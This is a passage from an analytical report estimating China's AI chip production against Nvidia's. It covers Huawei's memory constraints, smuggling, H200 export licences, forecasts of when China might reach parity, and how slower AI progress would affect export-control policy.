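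Huawei's shipments so far suggest that 1.5 million chips may be a little high. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC cited by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. If it shipped the same number in both halves, the total would be 1.14 million, and with the same mix of chips its output would be about 2.9% of Nvidia's.

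The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the estimate. They need 960,000 stacks, four per chip, yet no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but Downing found no company named as its manufacturer. A shortfall would have little effect on the 2026 total, because these chips account for 14% of Huawei's computing power, but it would make CXMT's planned increases for 2027 and 2028 less credible.

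### Why Nvidia stays about 100 times ahead

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors that multiply together: how much more usable memory Nvidia has, and how much more computing power it gets from each GB.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
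| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory output should grow quickly from a very low base. In this model, Huawei's supply grows almost twelvefold between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's less than doubles. If nothing else changed, Nvidia's lead over Huawei would fall to about 30 times.

But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028 most of Nvidia's production should be Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI expects it to be nearly three times as powerful as the B300, one of Nvidia's main chips in 2026, with slightly less memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 should be twice as powerful as the 950DT but have three times the memory of the 950DT's 96 GB version, so Huawei would get a third less computing power from each GB than in 2026. The larger memory has advantages, such as room for bigger AI models, but while memory is scarce it reduces the number of chips Huawei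 can build.

### What more subsidies could change

Subsidies can help most by increasing China's supply of memory. If they doubled China's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Huawei could make twice as many chips and reach about 2% of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia, Nvidia would still have nine times as much computing power.

CXMT may not need much more money to expand. It made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM capacity. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to reach 490,000 only in 2030. If CXMT used a fifth of the 500,000 wafers for HBM, the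 share Epoch AI assumes for 2028, it would make 100,000 HBM wafers a month, the same as in the model.

CXMT also has to choose how much ordinary DRAM and how much HBM to make. Ordinary DRAM is extremely profitable now and much easier to produce, so every wafer CXMT moves to HBM probably costs it some profit. The government could pay CXMT to switch, or press it to, since state investors own a large part of the company. Either might increase the supply of AI chips sooner than paying for another DRAM fab.

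Subsidies do less to improve the performance of each chip. Huawei plans to give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times the performance of the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package, about 3.3 times as much if nothing else changes. The state can pay for more wafers and packaging equipment, but bigger packages are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes all the memory inside. Nvidia is also making its packages bigger, and its dies are denser. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

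Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. If the Ascend 960 had 144 GB instead of 288, the same memory supply would be enough for twice as many chips, each with less room for large models. SMIC would eventually run short of logic dies, but that limit seems far off. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the 950's. If 40% work and each chip needs two, a wafer yields 28 chips, and SMIC could make the logic dies for Huawei's entire 2026 supply of 950s in about three weeks. The real margin is probably smaller, since phone makers and more than a dozen other AI chip designers also want SMIC's advanced wafers.

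Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, although Epoch cites forecasts of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That makes 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. If Huawei builds only the Ascend 980, which is eight times as powerful as the 950 and has 384 GB of memory, it could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or about 3 to 4.5 million chips.

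That would be a very large increase, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. If Nvidia only doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, the figure would fall to 6–9%. This calculation is very rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the 980.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, and argued that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would soon become the main constraint. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of US export controls, and SMIC's output was growing, but Huawei had too little HBM to use all these dies. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign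 HBM.

Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that memory would become the bottleneck, but their estimate of the total was probably wrong. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, so it will pass 1 million unless shipments fall by a quarter in the second half. They had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and for running AI services at large scale. Huawei has since designed a chip around similar memory, and that chip makes up half of its expected output. Their estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures.

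In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued against the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. His middle forecast was that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His aggressive forecast doubled each of those figures, and in it Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

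| Estimate | Huawei's chips, 2025 | Huawei's chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Just under 4% in 2026 |

McGuire's aggressive forecast for 2025 was about right, and his middle one was much too low. The US Department of Commerce was further off when it claimed in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei alone shipped more than 300,000 in the first half, according to IDC, although many of them contained dies from TSMC. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make, but the computing power of Huawei's chips has stayed at a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's because Nvidia's output also grew fast.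 McGuire's forecast of 1–2% for 2027 can't be checked yet.

### China's other chip designers

Huawei's output understates China's total supply because other companies also sell AI chips there. Chinese and foreign companies shipped about 2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC data that Baptista and Pan cite. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Smaller designers are growing quickly. Moore Threads and MetaX each had third-quarter revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. That was almost 19 times as much as a year earlier for Moore Threads and nearly five times as much for MetaX.

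T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, the five companies would produce about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips, which would give a total of 1.1 million.

Nvidia also has competitors, such as Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the companies that use the rest get as much computing power from each GB, world output is about 44 million H100-equivalents. China's 1.1–1.5 million would be 2.5–3.4% of that, slightly less than Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia therefore doesn't understate China's relative output.

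Chinese chip designers compete for the same HBM, so more designers don't necessarily mean more chips. If Cambricon buys a stack that Huawei would have used, the national total barely changes. The total rises when a designer finds another kind of memory or gets more computing power from each GB.

Unit counts can be misleading because a cheap chip for running small models counts as much as a powerful one for training large models. IDC expects the number of AI chips shipped in China to grow by 19% in 2026. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by 83%, to 5 million, according to a Global Times report that cites Chinese media. The two firms must be counting different products, and converting either figure into computing power requires knowing which chips it includes.

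### Stockpiled and smuggled memory

Huawei could make so many chips in 2025 largely because Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies had collected about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

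Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that Huawei will use up the last of it in 2026. A subsidy could help pay for such a stockpile, but once the controls take effect, it can't replace one except through smuggling.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors suspected of selling restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and treated everything above their normal sales as smuggled HBM. This method would miss other smugglers and could count legal sales as smuggling. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

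Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, its output would rise to only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, which the Chinese state could probably afford, but getting that much past customs officials and HBM makers every year would be much harder. Smuggling in just as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply would still double Huawei's output.

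### Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200

Finished foreign chips could add to China's computing power faster than any Chinese fab could. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has faster memory. McGuire warned that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

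Actual sales were much smaller. The US government published its licensing rule in January 2026. Under the rule, it reviews each application separately and caps a seller's shipments to China at half of its shipments to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia and AMD applied to export 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data that a House committee released and Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The approved chips would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's whole estimated output for 2026.

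In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips and required them to get permission for each import. The first deliveries under these permits arrived in August. Most of the chips that the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

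Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

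The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The Chinese government has kept them out of the mainland even though Chinese AI companies are short of chips. It seems willing to accept a larger shortage now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, a form of support that no subsidy total includes.

Nvidia's other sales in China are a larger source of uncertainty. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips there in the first half of 2026 but did not say which models they were. Few could have been licensed H200s if exports were still minimal in mid-July. If they were all H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, they would add about 0.1 million H100-equivalents. If they were all smuggled B200s, they would add about 1.5 million, more than Huawei's output for the whole year. The true figure is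 probably well below 1.5 million, but some advanced chips were likely smuggled. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's model, but engineers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's computing power in 2026 would be 2.9% of Nvidia's instead of 3.8%.

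Much of the shortfall comes from software. Nvidia's programming tools are more mature, and DeepSeek once gave up on training a model on Ascend chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But software can improve without better factories. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the software on identical Nvidia machines raised their output almost fivefold. As more Chinese developers work with Ascend chips, they will find and fix more software problems.

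Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and Huawei's newest is designed to link 8,192. But distant chips in a system that large have to share connections, so it works well only if most communication stays between neighbouring chips. Even if Huawei used all 1.5 million of its 2026 chips, it could build only about 180 of these systems.

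For some work, how fast a chip can read its memory matters more than how fast it can calculate. Huawei is closer to Nvidia by this measure. A 950DT can read data half as fast as Nvidia's B300, although it has less than a sixth of the B300's computing power for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM will have 1.4% of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Including Huawei's other chips would raise the 2026 figure to about 5%. Estimates based only on computing power therefore understate how well China can run existing models for large numbers of users.

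China may also have chip factories that outsiders know little about. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and was building its own fabs through a network of affiliated companies. Extra logic dies would add little to output while memory is scarce, but a hidden memory plant could change the estimate considerably. If it doubled the supply of Chinese HBM in 2028, Huawei's share would rise from about 1% to 2%.

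Huawei is working on memory of its own. In late November 2026 TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that the company would present a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM its South Korean rivals mass-produce. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?*, Huawei bonds whole wafers together, five of them on top of a control chip, which requires very precise alignment. It also means that Huawei can't discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only

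0.90^5 ≈ 59%

of the stacks would consist entirely of good ones. A conference paper can show that a design works, but says little about how many stacks a factory can make.

The estimate for 2028 also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each Rubin Ultra chip, which it has not announced. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. Early reports put the figure at 1 TB, four times as much, while more recent ones put it as low as 192 GB. Nvidia is short of memory too, so with 1 TB per chip it could build only about a quarter as many, and its lead over Huawei would shrink from about 100 times to about 25 times.

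## What slower AI progress would mean for China's catch-up

Chinese chipmakers would have more time to catch up if AI advanced more slowly than its developers expect. How much the extra time would help depends on what slows down. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and armies as deeply as industrialisation did, could arrive later, say in 2040 instead of 2030. Or it could arrive on time but spread gradually, because companies need years to reorganise their work around it. Forecasters call the first case a longer timeline and the second a slower takeoff.

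If powerful AI arrives later, Chinese companies have more years to build fabs and develop chipmaking machines before chips matter most. A gradual takeoff doesn't give them extra time beforehand, but it makes any single year less important, because the chips each country adds over the decade after it starts also count. In a fast takeoff, the country with the most chips at the start might gain an irreversible lead.

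| | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival around 2030 | Chips already installed or on order decide the outcome | The United States starts far ahead, and China has years to add chips |
| Arrival around 2040 | Chinese fabs have had time to grow, and the gap in that year decides | China may have a large supply from the start, so how well each country uses AI matters more |

### Manheim's argument

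In 2025 the researcher David Manheim argued that the United States had little to gain from policies on where chips are made, whatever the speed of AI progress. His argument has five premises:

1. A new fab takes years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there.
2. If AI takes off within a few years, the fabs that matter already exist or are under construction, so new chip policy comes too late.
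3. If AI only adds 1–5% to annual economic growth by 2030, it will spread around the world long before any country gains a decisive advantage.
4. During that gradual spread, the countries that use AI most will benefit most, wherever the chips are made.
5. If takeoff comes after 2035, Chinese investment will "swamp western production".

The first two premises are strong for fabs but weaker for export controls. Building a fab takes more than a year, but a government can stop a shipment of finished chips in a day, and the loss affects AI systems within a year or two.

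Manheim bases the third premise on market forces. He argues that chips go where they earn the most, and that a ban works like a tax, raising their price without stopping the trade. He adds that China's cheap electricity could make up for less efficient chips, since a chip that is a quarter as efficient costs no more to run if electricity costs a quarter as much.

But electricity is a small part of the cost. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,200 watts, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). Running continuously for five years, it would use about $4,200 of electricity at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts the chip's price at roughly $40,000 and assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. Matching the peak computing power of one B300 takes almost seven 950DTs, which would cost $135,000. Even free electricity would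 recover little of the extra $95,000. Manheim's point holds up better for work that depends on memory speed, where two 950DTs match one B300 for about the same total price.

The fourth premise rests on a comparison with oil. The countries that built industries with oil gained more from it in the long run than the companies that extracted and refined it. In the same way, if Chinese factories adopted AI agents while American regulators kept agents out of American ones, China could gain more from AI even if all the chips were American. AI models spread easily. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of openly released models, points out that chip controls "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained". Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model. But a country still needs chips to run a model for millions of users.

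### The replies, and what Manheim conceded

A commenter named Peter, who works on chip export policy, objected that Manheim had considered only very short and very long timelines. He agreed that China could probably catch up to a large extent after 2035, but thought this much less likely before then. That leaves a decade in which a lead could matter. With ten times as much computing power, the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China, even if their models were equally good. It could also use these workers to improve chip design, software and data centres, so a lead of two or three years might bring advantages that last beyond 2035.

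Peter also thought that export controls could work even if some chips got through. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions, but through 2024 and 2025 it received about $15–20 a barrel less than the world price. Smugglers can likewise bring chips into China, but at higher prices and in smaller numbers.

Erich Grunewald, who has studied Chinese chipmaking, questioned the claim that Chinese investment would far exceed everyone else's. He cited a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. The comparison varies a good deal by year, and in 2024 China bought almost as much equipment as South Korea, Taiwan and North America combined. Manheim replied that he meant a decade or more from now, when a long embargo would have given the Chinese government more reason to spend.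 He admitted that a state-directed economy may also invest heavily in the wrong technology and find it hard to change course.

Grunewald thought more money would not solve China's lithography problem quickly. He expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years and plausibly well into the 2030s. He also thought DUV machines would reach a hard limit at around the 2 nm or 1.4 nm node, even with perfect multi-patterning. Controls on chipmaking machines could therefore reduce China's computing power well into the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s. Manheim replied that controls introduced in 2025 would start to affect AI systems only around 2030, too late to matter if AI takes off by then.

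Manheim and Grunewald also disagreed about whether it matters who owns the chips. Manheim had assumed that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. Grunewald pointed out that the US government could order cloud companies to cut them off. It has since started to do so with its November 2026 rule on remote use. Chinese privacy law also makes it harder to process data abroad, and in a conflict a government could seize any chips on its territory.

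Manheim conceded that renting is a poorer substitute for owning than he had assumed, and that he had not properly separated controls on finished chips from the slower-acting controls on chipmaking machines. He also accepted that where chips are made matters for security, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for hidden backdoors. He came to think that export controls probably do matter, but he remained doubtful about policies to move chip production. He still expected the heaviest users of AI to gain the most.

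Neither side calculated when Chinese production might catch up, although Manheim's fifth premise depends on it.

### How many years parity would take

A simple formula shows what catching up would require. The gap is Nvidia's yearly output of AI computing power divided by Huawei's. Let r be the factor by which Huawei's output grows each year, divided by the factor for Nvidia. If Huawei's output triples while Nvidia's doubles, r is 1.5. The gap shrinks by a factor of r each year, so

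years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of a 100-fold gap in 2028, for a Huawei that uses only Chinese memory.

| How much faster Huawei's output grows each year (r) | Years to parity | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 21 | 2049 |
| 1.41 times | 13 | 2041 |
| 2 times | 7 | 2035 |

The middle row continues the pace that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2026 to 2028, when the gap halves in two years, or shrinks by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) each year. Manheim's date of 2035 would require Huawei to gain on Nvidia considerably faster than that.

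The table is an illustration, because nobody can know r for the 2030s. It assumes that r stays constant, although a working Chinese EUV machine could raise it suddenly and a new Nvidia design could lower it. In Epoch AI's projection, Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year. If it kept doubling until 2041, Nvidia would be making about 800 billion H100-equivalents a year, so growth must slow long before then. The date of parity depends on which company slows down more.

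The size of the starting gap matters less than r. Including China's other chip designers and Nvidia's competitors would make the 2028 gap about 150-fold, based on how Epoch AI expects companies to divide the memory supply. At r = 1.41, this wider gap would delay parity by only about a year.

Whether the gap is shrinking at all is less certain. The 1.41 pace counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in both years. Huawei's total output in 2026, including chips with stockpiled or slower memory, is already about 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone in 2028, it will fall further behind before it starts to catch up. In McGuire's aggressive forecast, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. That puts r below 1, so the formula gives no date for parity.

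The performance of individual chips shows how quickly such trends can change. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's lead in computing power per chip had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI now puts the lead at about sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Part of the difference comes from measuring calculations with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, because Nvidia's newer chips handle 4-bit numbers especially well. But anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected the gap to keep closing.

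Slower AI progress would bring parity closer only if it slowed Nvidia more than Huawei. In Epoch AI's projection, Huawei's output with Chinese memory grows about 2.8-fold a year. If disappointing AI progress cut Nvidia's growth from twofold to 1.4-fold a year and Huawei kept its pace, parity would take 7 years. If Huawei's growth fell by the same proportion, to about twofold, parity would still take about 13 years. If Huawei's growth fell further, to 1.75-fold, parity would take 21 years.

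Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028, which would be an extreme slowdown, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030 in Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory. Huawei would need almost three more years to catch up if it doubled its output each year.

### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work differ by about two decades. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from forecasters with strong track records. Its definition is stricter, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume that this happens before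 2100. According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years.

The table uses the formula to show how much these differences affect Nvidia's lead over Huawei in each of several years, again starting from a 100-fold gap in 2028.

| Year | r = 1.25 | r = 1.41 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
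| 2032 | 41 times | 25 times | 6 times |
| 2035 | 21 times | 9 times | Parity |
| 2040 | 7 times | 1.6 times | Parity passed |
| 2047 | 1.4 times | Parity passed | Parity passed |

Nvidia will still have a large lead when general AI arrives if Metaculus is right, at any of the three catch-up paces. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, that lead could be gone by then even at the slowest pace. Delaying general AI by three years from 2032 would make much less difference than delaying it by fifteen.

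Chinese AI companies could also match an American model without matching American chip production. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a developer with a hundredth of a rival's computing power could train an equally capable model about four years later. At a factor of 60, the delay would be about one year. These figures assume that the developer learns the better methods and gets no additional chips.

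If slower AI progress meant slower improvement in training methods, the delay would grow. If methods improved by a factor of 2 a year, a developer with a hundredth of the computing power would need almost seven years to make up the difference. Chinese fabs would have more time to expand, but Chinese AI companies would wait longer for better methods to compensate for their lack of chips.

### Money and demand in a slowdown

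American AI depends heavily on private investors, who might leave if progress disappointed them. Segal puts private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. Large US technology companies could also cut their AI budgets, leaving Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers with less money for new products and factories.

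Chinese state investors could keep investing through such a slump, as Hefei did with CXMT in 2023. *Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, forecasts a downturn in ordinary memory in 2028 as the industry moves to a new generation of HBM, and calls this a natural window for China to catch up. Nobody can predict the memory market that precisely, but South Korean companies gained on their competitors in earlier downturns by investing when others stopped.

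Chinese chipmakers would lose customers in a slowdown too. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based largely on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Like American companies, they buy chips because they expect AI to make money. The Chinese government could replace some of the orders through its planned network of AI data centres, but it would have to pay for chips that few people needed.

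CXMT would lose even more, because its high profits depend on the memory shortage that the AI boom has caused. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in 218 billion yuan, nearly two-thirds of the capital in the Big Fund's third phase. If memory prices collapsed, the state would have to replace a large part of that money to keep CXMT expanding at the same rate.

Local governments might struggle to help. Many Chinese cities have had less to spend since the property slump reduced their income from selling land, and few could repeat Hefei's bet on CXMT. The central government has more money and could take over, but it would probably finance fewer companies. That might be an advantage for leading-edge chips, where China has too few machines and engineers to support many competing fabs.

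A short slump probably favours China, because state investors can wait for a recovery while private ones cut back. A slowdown of ten years or more is harder to judge. Over that long a period, politicians would begin to ask why the state was paying for AI chips that had brought little benefit, and could move the money to something else.

Lower demand would make it easier for China to meet its own needs without matching American production. Forkast cites a projection by the broker Bernstein that Chinese companies will supply 55% of the country's AI chips in 2027 and have more capacity than the country needs in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. These figures could both be true, because Bernstein compares Chinese supply with what Chinese customers would buy, and a country that buys few chips can easily be self-sufficient. The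 jump from 55% to over 100% in one year still looks optimistic, especially while memory is scarce. It would be more plausible if AI progress slowed and Chinese companies ordered fewer chips.

### Machines, stacked chips and AI's help with research

Slower AI progress would help China most with the chipmaking machines that take years to develop, however much money is spent. Barnett, citing the historian Chris Miller, notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Blablová and Rahman think each of China's main obstacles needs years of work "even with massive subsidies", and they expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the 2020s. A Chinese EUV machine that entered production in 2035 would come too late to matter much if transformative AI arrived in 2030, but Chinese foundries would have had ten years to learn to use it if transformative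 AI arrived in 2045.

Chinese companies may also find ways around the missing machines. Huawei's main long-term plan is to stack two or more layers of logic in one chip, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A chip with two layers can hold about twice as many transistors in the same area, even if SMIC can't make the transistors any smaller. Huawei reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Epoch AI.

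Export controls hinder this plan less than they hinder lithography. Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines that bond the layers together, and they have long experience in packaging. The Dutch company Besi leads the market for one kind of bonding machine. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a phone die of 137 mm². The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. If a manufacturer stacked untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones:

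0.70² ≈ 49%

0.12² ≈ 1.4%

Testing dies before stacking them, or using several smaller dies, would avoid some of this waste. Heat is another problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030. If AI matters most around then, the technique will hardly affect the outcome, but by 2040 Huawei could have gone through several generations of it. But Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei and on a much denser process. Slower AI progress would help Huawei catch up in stacking if it led Nvidia and TSMC to postpone new generations of chips, or if stacking reached physical limits that constrained Nvidia as well as Huawei.

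AI may speed up chip research by writing design software, checking circuits or searching for new materials. The country with more computing power would benefit first, and better chips would then give it still more computing power. If AI improves slowly, this feedback will be weaker. That favours China, which is behind, although its engineers would also get less help from AI in copying what ASML and TSMC already know.

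Even very capable AI might speed up chipmaking less than other research. A foundry has to process wafers to test a new method, and each wafer spends weeks in the fab. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, modelled a similar bottleneck in AI research. It estimated that a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people today, would speed up progress only 25-fold because they would have to share the same computers for experiments. Progress would probably speed up less if researchers also had to wait for fab time. The feedback from AI to better chips may therefore be slow to start in either country.

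### What the speed of AI means for export controls

The AI Futures Project expects export controls to make the greatest difference if AI takes off soon. Its 2025 post "Why America Wins" estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing power and China 15%. The project expected a smaller gap between the leading developers, with one Chinese national project using 10% of the world total and the leading US company 15–20%, because American computing power is divided among more competitors. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

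AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls were weakly enforced, but only in the late 2030s if they were strictly enforced. It agreed that China would be "in a strong position" if the decisive acceleration in AI progress came in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's newer estimates suggest this may be too generous to China for the early 2030s. Even in the most optimistic case for China, and assuming Nvidia stands still, the gap would be sevenfold in 2030. That is not a strong position in chips, though China might have compensating advantages such as electricity and manufacturing.

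Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). He divides the race into computing power, models and applications. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years in models. He says the Chinese government accepts this lag while it spends about ten years catching up in chips, and hopes to win by applying slightly older AI in factories, robots and weapons. That strategy makes sense if AI progresses slowly, but it would fail if a lead of one or two years were enough for the United States to reach superintelligence first.

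Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage "likely sometime in the 2030s". Until then, he thinks, US chip sales threaten the American lead much more than safety rules do. He estimates that the rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. He cites Institute for Progress projections that large chip exports could have reduced the advantage to about twofold in 2026.

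Exports on that scale didn't happen, largely because the Chinese government kept most of the licensed H200s out of the country. This supports Alexander's belief that China will develop its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. But it also means the US decision to allow sales damaged the American lead less than he feared.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) makes the opposite case. It argues that if superintelligence were close and required the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence isn't close, the same delay achieves much less, while American companies lose sales in the world's largest chip market to Chinese competitors. The commentary holds that AI progress has reached a plateau, and concludes that the US government was right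 to relax the controls.

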